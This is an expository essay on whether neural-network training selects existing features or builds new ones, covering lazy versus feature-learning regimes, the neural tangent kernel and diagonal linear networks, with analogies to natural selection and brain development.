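# Lazy training and feature learning: does training a neural network select features or build them?

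## What it means for training to select features or to build them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. These numbers start out random, and training adjusts them until the program does something useful. Suppose that a network has learned to sort photographs, and that some part of it now responds strongly to dogs and weakly to everything else. This dog detector could have come about in two ways. Training could have strengthened a part of the random network that already responded a little more to dogs than to other things. Or, if nothing in the random network picked out dogs, training could have formed the detector out of parts that did something else.

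The contrast between selecting and building features is close to the one researchers draw between *lazy training* and *feature learning*. In lazy training, the parts of the network stay almost unchanged, and training only finds a good way to combine them. In feature learning, the parts themselves change. But a network can change a great deal in training and still owe its success to a lucky fragment of its random start, called a lottery ticket. How far the parts moved therefore does not by itself settle whether selection or construction explains what the network learned.

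### How training works

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a deep-learning system by its architecture, data, task and learning rule.

The architecture consists of neurons in layers. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by an adjustable number called a *weight*, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the neuron's *activation*. The first layer receives the raw input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each later layer takes its inputs from the layer before, and the last layer produces the answer. The *width* of a layer is the number of neurons in it.

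The task enters through the *loss*, a single number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on the training data. The usual learning rule is *gradient descent*, which changes every weight w a little at each step:

new w = old w − η × (slope of the loss with respect to w)

The learning rate η scales each step. If raising a weight would raise the loss, the rule lowers that weight, and a steeper slope produces a larger change. The slope for each weight depends on the current values of the others, so the weights affect one another's paths during training.

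Before the first training step, the programmer sets each weight to a random starting value, typically drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. This is called *initialization*. The programmer also chooses the width of the curve, which matters a good deal.

A *feature* is a function of the input that some part of the network computes and later parts can use, such as "contains an edge here". A layer's features make up its *representation* of the input. Simon and colleagues point out that a researcher can record every weight, activation and gradient throughout training. The researcher can therefore go back to the random network that training started from and look for a dog detector there, which nobody can do with a brain. They argue that networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because their workings are hidden.

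### Lazy and feature-learning regimes

In the *lazy regime*, the weights move so little that the network behaves like a weighted combination of features fixed at initialization. A wide network can still learn this way, because a million neurons that each shift their output slightly can together change the total enough to fit the data. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) gives the standard result that, at infinite width, the weights barely leave their initial values and training becomes equivalent to an older statistical method that uses fixed features. It adds that practical networks often operate far from this limit. In the *feature-learning regime*, which many papers call the *rich* regime, the features adapt to the task.

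*Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) shows the difference in a small experiment that trained lazy and rich networks on the same circular classification task, with points in a square as inputs and a different spread of initial weights for each regime. The lazy network kept its mostly random initial representation, while the rich network developed a highly structured one.

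The regime also affects how well a network handles inputs it was not trained on. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) trained networks on a version of the XOR problem, in which the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two conditions holds, and withheld some of the inputs. Only the rich networks gave correct answers on the withheld inputs. They had learned low-dimensional representations that left out irrelevant inputs, whereas the lazy networks had high-dimensional representations determined by their initialization.

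How much training changes a network's features is usually a matter of degree, and networks can fall anywhere between the two extremes. According to *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026), changing the overall scale of the initial weights, or their relative scale across layers, moves a network along this range, and an intermediate point generalizes best for some tasks.

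### Two kinds of explanation

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober describes a classroom in which all the pupils read at the same level. The school may have admitted only children who already read at that level, or the teacher may have brought children of different abilities up to it. The admission rule would explain the make-up of the class, but not how any particular child learned to read. Teaching would explain each child's ability, and therefore the make-up of the class.

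A *selection explanation* accounts for a result by identifying which items in an existing set survived or gained strength. This set is the *repertoire*, such as the applicants in Sober's example or the features of a random network. A *developmental explanation* accounts for the result by describing how the items themselves changed or formed.

The biologists Levins and Lewontin (1983), in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, make the same distinction between theories of history. In what they call a transformational theory, a population changes because each member changes. The stars as a whole evolve because every star passes through the same life history, and on Lamarck's account giraffes acquired long necks because each giraffe stretched. In a variational theory such as Darwin's, members differ from one another, some types persist while others disappear, and the population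 changes "without any successive changes in the individual members".

Population biology has an exact way to separate the two, the Price equation. For the average value Z of some trait it reads:

change in average Z = Cov(Z, W) + average change in Z within lineages

W is the number of descendants an individual has relative to the average, and a "descendant" can simply be the same individual later on. The covariance, Cov(Z, W), measures how far individuals with high Z also have high W. The last term weights each individual by W. Suppose ten children apply to Sober's school, five reading at level 2 and five at level 4, an average of 3. If the school admits only the level-4 children, the average rises to 4, and the covariance accounts for the whole rise. If it admits everyone and teaches the weaker five to read at level 4, the average also rises to 4, but the last term accounts for the whole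 rise.

Similar bookkeeping works for a network whose output is a weighted sum of features, a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + …, where each h is a feature and each a the weight that the last layer gives it. If training turns every a into a′ and every h into h′, the output changes by

Σ (a′ − a) h + Σ a′ (h′ − h)

The sum on the left comes from reweighting the features the network had at the start, and the sum on the right comes from changes to those features. Both can be large in the same network.

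How much selection can explain is contested in biology. Sober held that natural selection cannot explain why an individual organism has the traits it has, and Karen Neander argued that it can. *What selection can and cannot explain* (Helgeson, 2013) responds to a later critic of Sober's position. Part of the answer depends on whether selection repeats. *Evolution and Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2014) separates distribution explanations, which take a set of variants as given and account for how common each one is, from origin explanations, which account for why any of a kind exist at all. A single round of filtering yields only a distribution explanation, but repeated rounds also contribute to origins. If an eye needs one more mutation on a certain genetic background, selection that makes this background common gives the mutation many more chances to occur on it.

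Godfrey-Smith contrasts this with the cosmologies of Empedocles and Lucretius, in which variety appeared in a period at the beginning of the world and the monsters then died out. Ordinary training is closer to the ancient picture than to Darwin's, because the weights are drawn at random only once. Shuffling the training examples adds some noise but does not supply new neurons. If a trained network has a feature that was not in the initial draw, gradient descent must have made it by changing the neurons that were drawn.

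The two kinds of explanation also don't have to compete. In biology, *Fit and Diversity* (online 2022) argues that selection explains adaptive evolution through the statistical structure of populations, development explains its causes in individuals, and a full account needs both.

### The same argument about brains

Neuroscientists have had a version of this debate about how children's brains develop. In *The neural basis of cognitive development*, Quartz and Sejnowski (1997) argued for construction over selection. Selectionists hold that the growing brain first produces a surplus of "prerepresentations", largely through its own internal processes, and that experience then eliminates the ones that aren't useful. Constructivists hold that experience guides the growth of new representations. We can test between the two by checking whether representational complexity falls after the initial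 surplus, as it should under selection, or rises, as it should under construction.

The test was hard to apply. Quartz and Sejnowski considered three physical measures: the number of synapses (the connections between brain cells), the branching of axons and the branching of dendrites, the two kinds of fibre that meet at synapses. In 1986 Pasko Rakic and colleagues found that the density of synapses in rhesus monkeys peaked between two and four months of age and then dropped steeply, which selectionists took as strong support. A larger study by the same group in 1994, of the prefrontal cortex of macaques, found no decline until puberty. Density is also an imperfect guide to the number of synapses, because a brain that grows at constant density is adding them.

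The test cannot be applied directly to artificial networks, because ordinary training neither adds nor removes neurons. One would have to count features or dimensions instead, and that count can mislead. In the XOR experiments, the feature-learning networks had lower-dimensional representations than the lazy ones. Judged by complexity alone, feature learning would look like pruning, even though it had adapted the networks' features to the task. The underlying question of whether a useful feature existed before training still applies.

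### Three questions for any trained network

These distinctions lead to three questions, which can have different answers in the same network.

1. **Was the item there before training?** The brain debate and the split between distribution and origin both turn on this. For a network it means inspecting the random weights, and it needs a standard of resemblance. Among millions of random neurons, some will respond slightly more to dogs by luck. A claim that the detector "was there" has to state how good it was, and whether its early lead predicts which part of the network ends up detecting dogs.
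2. **Did training change the items or only their shares?** This is Levins and Lewontin's contrast. In the formula above it asks how much of the change in output comes from each of the two sums.
3. **Did one item's gain cost another?** A type can become relatively more common without harming anyone. When rabbits first spread through Australia, Godfrey-Smith notes, the fittest proliferated and so did many of the less fit. Only once resources run short does an increase in one type force a decrease in another.

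The third question needs separate evidence, of the kind Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel found in an experiment in the 1960s. They covered one eye of newborn kittens for the first months of life, and afterwards most cells in the visual cortex responded only to the eye that had stayed open. Disuse alone doesn't explain this, because kittens that spent the same months in complete darkness largely kept the normal response to both eyes. The covered eye lost its connections because it was competing with the other eye, which was active.

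### Why one network can give different answers

"Item" could mean a neuron, a direction or a whole function. A *direction in activation space* is a particular weighted sum of a layer's activations. The next layer can use such a sum as easily as the activation of one neuron, so a network can use a feature that no single neuron computes.

Suppose a network has two neurons in its middle layer. Let s measure how dog-like the snout in a photograph is, and let g measure how much grass the photograph shows. At random initialization, one neuron happens to compute s + g and the other s − g. Training changes only the two weights that combine them, from 0.1 and −0.3 to 0.5 and 0.5. The output is −0.2s + 0.4g before training and s afterwards.

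| Item | There before training? | What training changed | Did one gain cost another? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two neurons | Yes, both | Their weights, from 0.1 and −0.3 to 0.5 each | No, both count for more |
| The directions s and g | Yes, both | Their weights, from −0.2 to 1 for s and from 0.4 to 0 for g | Depends on the photographs |
| The whole function | No | The function itself | There is no rival to compare |

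No neuron detects snouts before or after training. People who look for the feature would reach different conclusions, each correct for the unit they examine. Someone who inspects neurons one at a time would miss it, someone who looks for directions would find it in the random network, and someone who looks only at the output would say that training created it.

Whether the weight on grass fell because the weight on the snout rose depends on the data. If the two scores are uncorrelated, gradient descent changes each weight independently, and the grass would have lost its weight anyway. If most of the dogs were photographed on lawns, the scores are correlated. A positive weight on grass then removes part of the error that would otherwise have increased the weight on the snout, and vice versa.

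The choice of unit matters in real networks too, most of all in the lazy regime. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that treating the outputs of hidden neurons as the features can miss what drives a model's predictions. In very wide lazy networks each neuron's activation stays at its initial value, yet the paper shows that features under another definition do change during training. The formula with two sums suggests how both can hold, since each difference h′ − h is tiny but the formula adds up a great many of them. The method used to compare representations can also affect the result. In *Geometry-aware similarity metrics*, some established methods rated rich and lazy networks as almost identical, while the paper's own method distinguished them.

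When a layer has more neurons than there are training examples, some direction in it (a weighted sum of its neurons) will generally fit any labels on those examples, even random ones. In that sense nearly every feature is present at initialization, so its presence there doesn't explain what training did. A claim that training selected a feature is informative only if it specifies what kind of thing was selected, such as a neuron or a direction, and a set of candidates small enough that the feature could have been missing from it.

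## A very wide network whose features stay fixed

A selection explanation looks most likely to be literally true in the lazy regime, where the features stay fixed and training only changes how much each one counts. Mathematicians also understand this regime best, because they can solve the whole course of training by hand. The solution shows which features stay fixed, and why.

### From small weight changes to fixed features

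Write f(x) for a network's output on an input x, and w₁, w₂, … for all its weights. If training moves every weight only slightly, the output changes almost in proportion:

f(x) after training ≈ f(x) at the start + Σ (change in wⱼ) × φⱼ(x)

Here φⱼ(x) is the slope of the output on x with respect to weight j, measured at the starting weights. This approximation is called a first-order expansion. It works like replacing a curve with its tangent line near a point, so the slopes φ₁(x), φ₂(x), … are called *tangent features*. They depend only on the input and the random starting weights. The trained network is then a weighted sum of fixed features, and the coefficients are the weight changes. The sum is linear in the weights, but it can still be a very complicated function of x.

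A network with one hidden layer of m neurons makes this concrete. Let hᵢ(x) be the activation of neuron i, and let aᵢ be the weight that the output gives it:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aᵢ hᵢ(x)

The tangent feature of an output weight aᵢ is the activation hᵢ(x) divided by √m. The tangent feature of an input weight is aᵢ/√m times the corresponding part of the input, such as one pixel, when neuron i is on, and zero when it is off. The input weights' tangent features are therefore scaled copies of the input that random neurons switch on and off. A lazy network can use both groups of features, while a network with a frozen hidden layer and trained output weights can use only the first.

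### The tangent kernel and the exact solution

Suppose the network takes one small training step on a single example x′ whose correct answer is y′, and that the loss is half the squared error. Let e = f(x′) − y′ be the error. The slope of the loss with respect to weight j is e × φⱼ(x′), so gradient descent changes that weight by −η × e × φⱼ(x′). Putting these changes into the expansion gives the effect on the output for any other input x:

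change in f(x) = −η × e × K(x, x′), where K(x, x′) = Σ φⱼ(x) φⱼ(x′)

K, the *tangent kernel*, measures how much training on one input changes the output on another. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced it in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). If changing the same weights moves the outputs for two photographs in the same direction, K is large and a correction to one carries over to the other. If K is zero, training on one doesn't change the output for the other.

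All of this holds for one small step in any network. Over many steps K generally changes, because the slopes change as the weights move. Jacot and colleagues proved that this change disappears as the hidden layers become infinitely wide. In that limit K stays constant throughout training, at a value that depends only on the network's depth, its activation function and the spread of its starting weights.

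With K constant, the training equations have an exact solution. Let u(t) be the list of outputs on the training examples at time t, y the list of correct answers, and K the table of kernel values between every pair of training examples. If the steps are small, then

u(t) = y + e^(−ηKt) (u(0) − y)

and for a new input x, with k(x) the row of kernel values between x and the training examples and I the identity matrix,

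f(x) at time t = f(x) at the start + k(x) K⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηKt)) (y − u(0))

*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models Under Gradient Descent* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) gives a matching formula for each weight. The starting outputs and the kernel are enough to compute the course of training without running it. After a long time, the exponential term vanishes and the network reproduces every training answer exactly. Its prediction on a new input is its random starting output plus a correction interpolated from the training examples using K.

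The eigenvectors of K make the matrix exponential easier to interpret. Each eigenvector is a pattern of errors across the training examples that shrinks during training while the errors stay in the same proportion to one another. After time t, a fraction e^(−ηλt) of the error in that pattern remains, where λ is the eigenvalue. Suppose two training examples each have K = 1 with themselves and K = 0.8 with each other. If the network is too low on both by the same amount, correcting one also helps the other, and the eigenvalue is 1.8. If it is too low on one and too high on the other by the same amount, the corrections work against each other, and the eigenvalue is 0.2. So the network learns what the two inputs have in common nine times as fast as what distinguishes them.

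The gaps can be much larger for real data. For 512 images of handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues computed the three largest eigenvalues as 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The pattern with the largest eigenvalue has nearly the same value for every image. With a learning rate of 1, the network removes about 99% of the error in that pattern after 100 units of time, 10% of the error in the second pattern and 7.5% in the third.

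They also tested whether finite networks follow the theory. They chose a target that differed from the starting output by exactly one eigenvector, so that an infinitely wide network would approach it in a straight line. Networks with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 neurons per layer all deviated from the line, and the wider ones deviated less. The narrower networks also seemed to learn faster, probably because their kernels grew much more during training.

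### Why the weights need to move so little

Simple arithmetic explains why K stays constant. Suppose the network with one hidden layer has width m = 10,000, output weights of about 1 in size with random signs, and activations of about 1. The 10,000 terms in the sum Σ aᵢhᵢ mostly cancel, leaving a total of around √10,000 = 100. Dividing by √m = 100 gives a starting output of about 1.

If training has to raise the output by 1, the sum has to rise by 100. This happens if each output weight moves by 0.01 in the direction that helps, because 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. The sum of random contributions grows in proportion to √m, but the sum of coordinated changes grows in proportion to m. Each weight therefore needs to move only about 1/√m, which shrinks as the network gets wider.

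In the same example, the first-order expansion is accurate to about 1%. If a neuron's output weight and activation both shift by 0.01, the expansion leaves out the product of these two changes, 0.0001. Summed over 10,000 neurons and divided by 100, the omitted products come to 0.01, while the expansion captures a change of 1. Lee and colleagues proved a general version for deep networks trained on squared loss. If the learning rate is below a certain threshold and the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel is positive, the gap between a network and its first-order expansion stays of order 1/√m throughout training. In networks with three hidden layers that they trained for 131,072 steps on 128 digit images, the relative change in the weights fell as 1/√m in the first and last layers and as 1/m in the layers between them.

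The theorem holds for a fixed training set as the width grows. Lee and colleagues found that the gap widens with more training examples, so a network wide enough to be lazy on 128 images may not be lazy on 50,000.

The result also depends on dividing the sum by √m. If the network divides by m instead, a coordinated shift of 0.01 in every weight raises the output by only 0.01, so raising the output by 1 requires each weight to move by about 1, as much as its starting size. Features then change at any width, which is how networks in some infinite-width limits still learn them.

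### Laziness without width

Width turns out to be only one route to the lazy regime. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, give a criterion that applies to any smooth model with adjustable parameters, whether or not it is a neural network. For squared loss, training is lazy when

κ = (distance from the starting output to the target) × (curvature) / (slope)² is much smaller than 1

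The slope is how fast the output changes with the weights at the start, and the curvature is how fast the slope changes. The formula comes from estimating how much the slope changes during training. Moving the output a distance d with slope s takes a weight change of about d/s. With curvature c, this changes the slope by about c × d/s, which is a fraction c × d/s² of its original value. If the fraction is tiny, the tangent features at the end are nearly those at the start. A small κ is sufficient for lazy training but not necessary, so a model with a large κ can also be lazy.

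A model with a single weight can meet this condition. Suppose the output is α(w² − 1), the weight starts at w = 1, where the output is 0, and the target is 1.

- With α = 1, the weight has to reach about 1.41. The slope rises by 41% on the way, and κ = 0.5.
- With α = 100, the weight only has to reach about 1.005. The slope changes by 0.5%, and κ = 0.005.

Multiplying the output by a large number α makes the model lazy, because a tiny weight change is then enough to reach the target. This works only if the starting output is close to zero, since otherwise α also increases the distance to the target. Chizat and colleagues arrange this in networks by pairing neurons with the same input weights and opposite output weights, so that the outputs of each pair cancel at the start.

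Large starting weights have the same effect as a large α. In a network with one hidden layer and no constant terms, doubling every starting weight multiplies the output by four. Chizat and colleagues trained such a network, with only 20 neurons, on 15 points labelled by a three-neuron network. When the starting weights were small, the neurons turned towards the directions of those three neurons. When the starting weights were large, the neurons hardly moved, but the network still fitted the points almost perfectly. In a larger version, with 100-dimensional inputs, 50 neurons and 1,000 examples, the error on new inputs rose with the size of the starting weights until it levelled off at the error of the first-order expansion.

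The criterion also recovers the result for wide networks. Chizat and colleagues show that κ is at most of order 1/√m when the network's output is divided by √m, which is consistent with the 1% omission at width 10,000.

### The three questions

If the items are tangent features, all of them existed before training, but that explains as little here as it does for directions in a large layer. Jacot and colleagues proved that if all inputs have the same length and the activation function is not a polynomial, every eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel is positive. Given enough time, such a network will fit any answers to its training examples, including random ones. Sensible and random answers differ in how fast the network learns them and how well the result carries over to new inputs.

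Smaller networks can lack the features a task needs. Chizat and colleagues trained a network of 50 neurons on 100-dimensional inputs, using fresh examples throughout so that it could not succeed by fitting a limited set of points. The network ended with a higher error when it started from large weights, which made training lazy, than when it started from small ones. Its fixed features could not express the right function, and lazy training could not build the missing ones.

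To the accuracy of the expansion, training changes only the coefficients of the tangent features, and the features themselves are the same functions after training as before.

The error in each eigenvector pattern shrinks at its own rate, regardless of the others, so reducing the error in one does not increase it in another.

Individual tangent features affect one another, but mildly. Suppose that a network has two of them, with values 3 and 1 on the only training example, and that the output has to rise by 1. Gradient descent changes each coefficient in proportion to its feature's value, so the coefficients change by 0.3 and 0.1, since 3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 1. Without the stronger feature, the weaker one's coefficient would have changed by 1. The stronger feature therefore reduces the weaker one's change but doesn't eliminate it, whereas a rule that kept only the strongest feature would have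 produced changes of one third and 0.

This sharing happens in general because lazy training finds the way of fitting the training data that has the smallest sum of squared weight changes, called the *minimum-norm solution*. In the example that sum is 0.10, against 0.11 for using the strong feature alone. One large change adds more to the sum than several small ones with the same total, so the solution spreads the changes over every feature that responds to the training examples. Unlike the kitten's covered eye, the features do not lose connections they already had.

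### Is this selection?

There is a reasonable case that training a very wide network whose features stay fixed is a form of selection. The features are the population, and they stay the same while only their relative importance changes, which is what Levins and Lewontin meant by a variational process. In the Price equation, the last term, for change within lineages, is zero.

Training also doesn't use all features equally. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* gives the example of fitting a curve with more polynomials than data points. In the standard version of these polynomials, those of high degree take smaller values on average, so they need larger coefficients to have the same effect. Gradient descent therefore fits as much as it can with the low-degree polynomials and uses the rest sparingly, to fit what is left over. The paper applies the same reasoning to lazy networks,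 where the tangent kernel's eigenvalues determine which patterns training favors. If training on the digits stopped after 100 units of time, patterns with very small eigenvalues would contribute almost nothing to the result.

But two features of natural selection are missing, and they matter for what a selection explanation can do.

One is growth in proportion to current numbers. A type of rabbit with no members cannot spread, and a type with twice as many members produces about twice as many offspring, other things being equal. In lazy training the change to a weight is −η × e × φⱼ(x′), and the current size of that feature's coefficient does not appear in it. A feature that already counts for a lot gets no advantage from doing so. (This changes when a network starts from very small weights, where a head start can compound.)

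Selection also depends on which individuals are present. Natural selection works on differences between particular variants, and a lottery ticket is supposed to owe its success to its particular starting values. But the tangent kernel of a very wide network is a sum over so many random weights that it comes out nearly the same for every random draw. Lee and colleagues found that the kernel of a network of width m differs from the infinite-width value by about 1/√m. If every neuron were replaced with a new draw from the same bell curve, a correction on one training example would still carry over to other inputs in nearly the same way. The particular draw matters only through the random starting outputs, which determine how large a correction each training example needs and leave some noise in the predictions on new inputs.

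To explain learning as selection, we have to identify which features gained. In a lazy network they all gain, in proportion to how strongly they respond to the training examples, so no subset is selected. *Reweighting* is a better description. The kernel explains what the network learned, because it determines how a correction on one input spreads to others. This fits usage in the field, where Chizat and colleagues use "feature selection" for networks whose neurons move, like the 20-neuron network that found the three relevant directions, and not for lazy ones.

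### Do lazy networks learn features after all?

Lazy networks sometimes generalize well, and *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* examines how they could do so without extracting any features. The paper finds that the features that change during training are whole layers rather than single neurons.

The arithmetic behind this is sound. Suppose again that activations are about 1 in size and that each shifts by 1/√m. Treat the activations of the whole layer as one long list of numbers, and measure its length as one would measure an arrow, by the square root of the sum of squares:

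| Width of the layer | Shift in each activation | Length of the layer's activations | Length of the shift | Shift relative to the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |

Each neuron's shift vanishes as the layer widens, but the length of the combined shift across all neurons does not. The combined shift also matters for the output. If every activation moves in the direction that its own output weight favours, 10,000 shifts of 0.01 raise the output by 1, as much as the output weights contributed in the earlier calculation. Jacot and colleagues had already pointed out that the limiting kernel has one part from training the last layer and another from training the layers below it. A lazy network therefore learns through its hidden layer as well as its output weights, unlike a network with a fixed hidden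 layer and a trained output. Both sums in the earlier bookkeeping formula are substantial when the items are neurons, whereas only the coefficients change when the items are tangent features.

The experiment in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* gives weaker support. It measured how far the last hidden layer moved when networks with two hidden layers were trained on text. The length of the shift averaged 4.9 at width 10,000 and 10.6 at width 30,000. At the smaller width it was about 51 times the largest shift of any single neuron, so at least about 2,600 neurons must have moved. But the largest single shift also grew with width, from 0.096 to 0.138, when in a lazy network it should shrink. The length of the shift also grew faster than the length of the layer's activation vector would. This looks more like networks that were not fully lazy than like feature learning within the lazy regime.

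The paper also proves that the inner product of a layer's activations on two inputs (multiply them neuron by neuron and add up the products) changes during training, even as the layer grows without limit. This counts as a change in features only if a feature means the layer as a whole and the change is measured in absolute terms. The starting inner product grows in proportion to the layer's width m while the change stays bounded, so the change divided by m shrinks to zero as the layer grows. The paper notes that, unlike earlier work, it keeps the last hidden layer finite and lets only the other layers grow to infinity. Jacot and colleagues' theorem takes all the hidden layers to infinity.

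Which definition is better depends on what one wants features for. If a feature is something that later parts of a network can use, a natural test is to train a new output layer on top of the trained hidden layer for a different task. How this new layer learns depends on the inner products divided by the width, which stop changing in a very wide network. When Lee and colleagues measured them in the digit experiment, their relative change fell almost as fast as 1/m. Training on the first task would therefore help almost nothing with the second.

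Yang and Hu had tried a test of this kind in 2021, using the internal representations of words in an infinitely wide lazy network to solve analogies. The network scored close to zero. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* objects that their network had a single hidden layer and no nonlinear activation function, so the activations for different words started out unrelated. With two hidden layers and a nonlinear function, they are correlated from the start. But in the infinite-width limit, this starting correlation depends only on how much the two inputs overlap. Each word has its own separate input, so no two words overlap and every pair starts with the same correlation, with "Paris" as similar to "turnip" as it is to "France". Any knowledge of which words belong together has to come from training, and the relative change that training makes to the hidden activations goes to zero as the network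 widens.

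## A small linear network trained from large and from small starting weights

Lazy training reweights fixed features without selecting any of them. In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) analyse a model small enough to check by hand whether the feature-learning regime builds new features. Changing the size of the starting weights moves the model from one regime to the other, while its inputs stay the same in both.

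The model predicts

f(x) = (u₁² − v₁²) x₁ + (u₂² − v₂²) x₂ + …

and every weight u and v starts at the same value α. The coefficient of each input is β = u² − v². Subtracting v² allows negative coefficients, and it makes every coefficient zero at the start, whatever α is. Drawn as a network, the model gives each input its own hidden neurons and never mixes it with the others, so researchers call it a *diagonal linear network*. It can express exactly the same functions as ordinary linear regression. If large and small starting weights lead to different results, the difference has to come from how the weights move.

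### One input

Suppose the only training input is 1 and its correct output is 1. Let the loss be e²/2, where e = f(x) − 1. The slope of the loss is 2ue for u and −2ve for v, so each step of gradient descent multiplies u by (1 − 2ηe) and v by (1 + 2ηe). The output starts too low, so e is negative, and u grows by the same percentage as v shrinks. If the steps are small, the product uv therefore stays at α². Training stops when u² − v² = 1, which together with uv = α² determines the final weights.

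The tangent kernel, which measures how much a correction on one input changes the output on another, is 4(u² + v²) here and starts at 8α².

| Starting weight α | u | v | Tangent kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 → 10.025 | 10 → 9.975 | 800 → 800.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 → 1.00 | 0.1 → 0.01 | 0.08 → 4.00 |

At α = 10, changing each weight by 0.25% is enough to fit the answer, and the kernel hardly changes because the gain from u cancels the loss from v. At α = 0.1, u grows tenfold and the kernel grows fifty-fold. This is consistent with the criterion from Chizat and colleagues, since κ is 1/(4α²) for this model, or 0.0025 at α = 10 and 25 at α = 0.1.

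Woodworth and colleagues note that researchers call the small-α regime "feature-learning" because the tangent kernel changes during training and in a sense adapts to the data. But this network's only feature is its input, which training does not change.

### Two inputs and one example

The two regimes also learn different coefficients when the network has two inputs. Suppose there is one training example, with a strong input of 2, a weak input of 1 and a target output of 2. Any coefficients with 2β₁ + β₂ = 2 fit it perfectly, including (1, 0), (0, 2) and (0.8, 0.4).

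The size of α determines which of these training reaches. Each step multiplies u by a factor that depends on the error and on the input's value. If s stands for four times the error accumulated over training (the sum of y − f over time), then for an input with value x

u² = α² e^(xs), v² = α² e^(−xs), and β = α² (e^(xs) − e^(−xs))

The value of s is the same for both inputs, and training stops when it is large enough to fit the example. Solving for it gives these coefficients:

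| α | Strong input | Weak input | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.400 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.803 | 0.394 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 0.097 | 0.92 | 1.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.010 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

When α = 10, the factor α² is 100, so a tiny s is enough. The difference of exponentials is then about 2xs, so each coefficient is proportional to its input's value. This gives (0.8, 0.4), the solution with the smallest sum of squares, which is the minimum-norm solution that lazy training finds in general.

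When α = 0.01, each u² starts at 0.0001. For the strong input's coefficient to reach about 1, its u² has to grow 10,000-fold, so e^(2s) = 10,000. The weak input has half the value, so its u² grows by the square root of that factor, e^s = 100, and reaches only about 0.01. The result is close to (1, 0), which has the smallest sum of absolute values of any solution. Such a solution is *sparse*, meaning that most of its coefficients are zero or nearly zero.

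Woodworth and colleagues prove the general result. Of all the coefficients that fit the training data, training from equal weights α ends at those that minimize

α² Σ q(βᵢ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2)

For small z, q(z) is about z²/4, so with large α the formula reduces to the sum of squares. For large z, q(z) is about |z| ln|z|. The logarithm changes slowly, so as α shrinks towards zero the formula approaches a multiple of the sum of absolute values. Woodworth and colleagues show that choosing the solution with the smallest weight changes, as lazy training does, gives the same answers as the formula at the two extremes but different ones in between.

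The training example does not determine which solution is better. For a new input in which only the weak input is present, with value 1, the lazy network predicts 0.4 and the network trained from small weights predicts about 0.01. The lazy network would be right if the true coefficients were (0.8, 0.4), but the sparse solution has the advantage when only a few inputs matter. Woodworth and colleagues consider a problem with d random inputs, of which r determine the answer. The number of examples needed is proportional to r log d for the sparse solution and to d for the lazy one. With 1,000 inputs of which 5 matter, r log d is about 35, while d is 1,000.

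The sparse limit is hard to reach when two inputs are almost equally good. Suppose their values are 1 and 0.9 and the target is 1. Training from α = 0.01 ends with coefficients of about (0.73, 0.30), and getting the weaker one down to 0.01 requires a starting weight of about 10⁻¹⁰. This fits a theorem of Woodworth and colleagues, in which a moderately large α gets close to the least-squares solution but the sparse one can require an exponentially small α. Training is also slower from smaller starting weights, because a weight of exactly zero never moves. In deeper versions of the model, with three or more weights multiplied together, α does not need to be nearly as small.

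### Growth in proportion to size

The two regimes differ because of one property of squared weights. Unlike a coefficient in ordinary linear regression, u² changes in proportion to its own size:

change in u² per unit of time = g u², where g = 4 (y − f) x

With large starting weights, this makes little difference because u² changes by only a small percentage. With small starting weights, the growth is exponential, so a modest advantage in growth rate becomes a large difference in size.

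Amid and Warmuth (2020), in *Reparameterizing Mirror Descent as Gradient Descent*, show that, in the limit of small steps, gradient descent on squared weights is the same as a known method that multiplies each coefficient by an exponential factor. They credit this case to Ethan Akin's 1979 work on the geometry of population genetics.

Biologists use the same mathematics for natural selection. Let pᵢ be the share of a type in a population, gᵢ its fitness (its growth rate) and ḡ the average fitness of the population. The *replicator equation* says

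change in pᵢ per unit of time = pᵢ (gᵢ − ḡ)

so a type with above-average fitness gains share. The network's squared weights follow this equation exactly. If each square grows at the rate gᵢ, dividing by the total to get shares subtracts the average rate. For u² the fitness is 4(y − f)x, and for v² it is minus that. With two inputs and α = 0.01, the population consists of four squares with a quarter of the total each, and training ends with the strong input's u² at about 99%.

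The comparison with a biological population fails at the end of training. When fitness stays constant, the replicator equation eventually concentrates the whole population on the fittest types, as *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) points out. In the network, every fitness contains the factor y − f, which falls to zero once the network fits the example. Selection then stops, and the weak input's coefficient stays at 0.01.

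The starting values matter less than the lottery ticket idea suggests. If the weak input starts with a seed of 0.01 and the strong one with a seed 100 times smaller, training ends at about (0.61, 0.78), so the head start cancels most of the strong input's advantage. With seeds of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸, it ends at (0.995, 0.010), just as it did from equal seeds of 0.0001. Smaller seeds leave more time for the difference in growth rates to compound, while the head start stays the same. Woodworth and colleagues prove that the relative sizes of the starting weights have no effect in the limit of small α, although they do affect the lazy solution. The starting ratio still matters when inputs are equally fit. Two identical inputs with seeds of 0.0001 and 0.0003 end up with coefficients in the ratio of 1 to 3.

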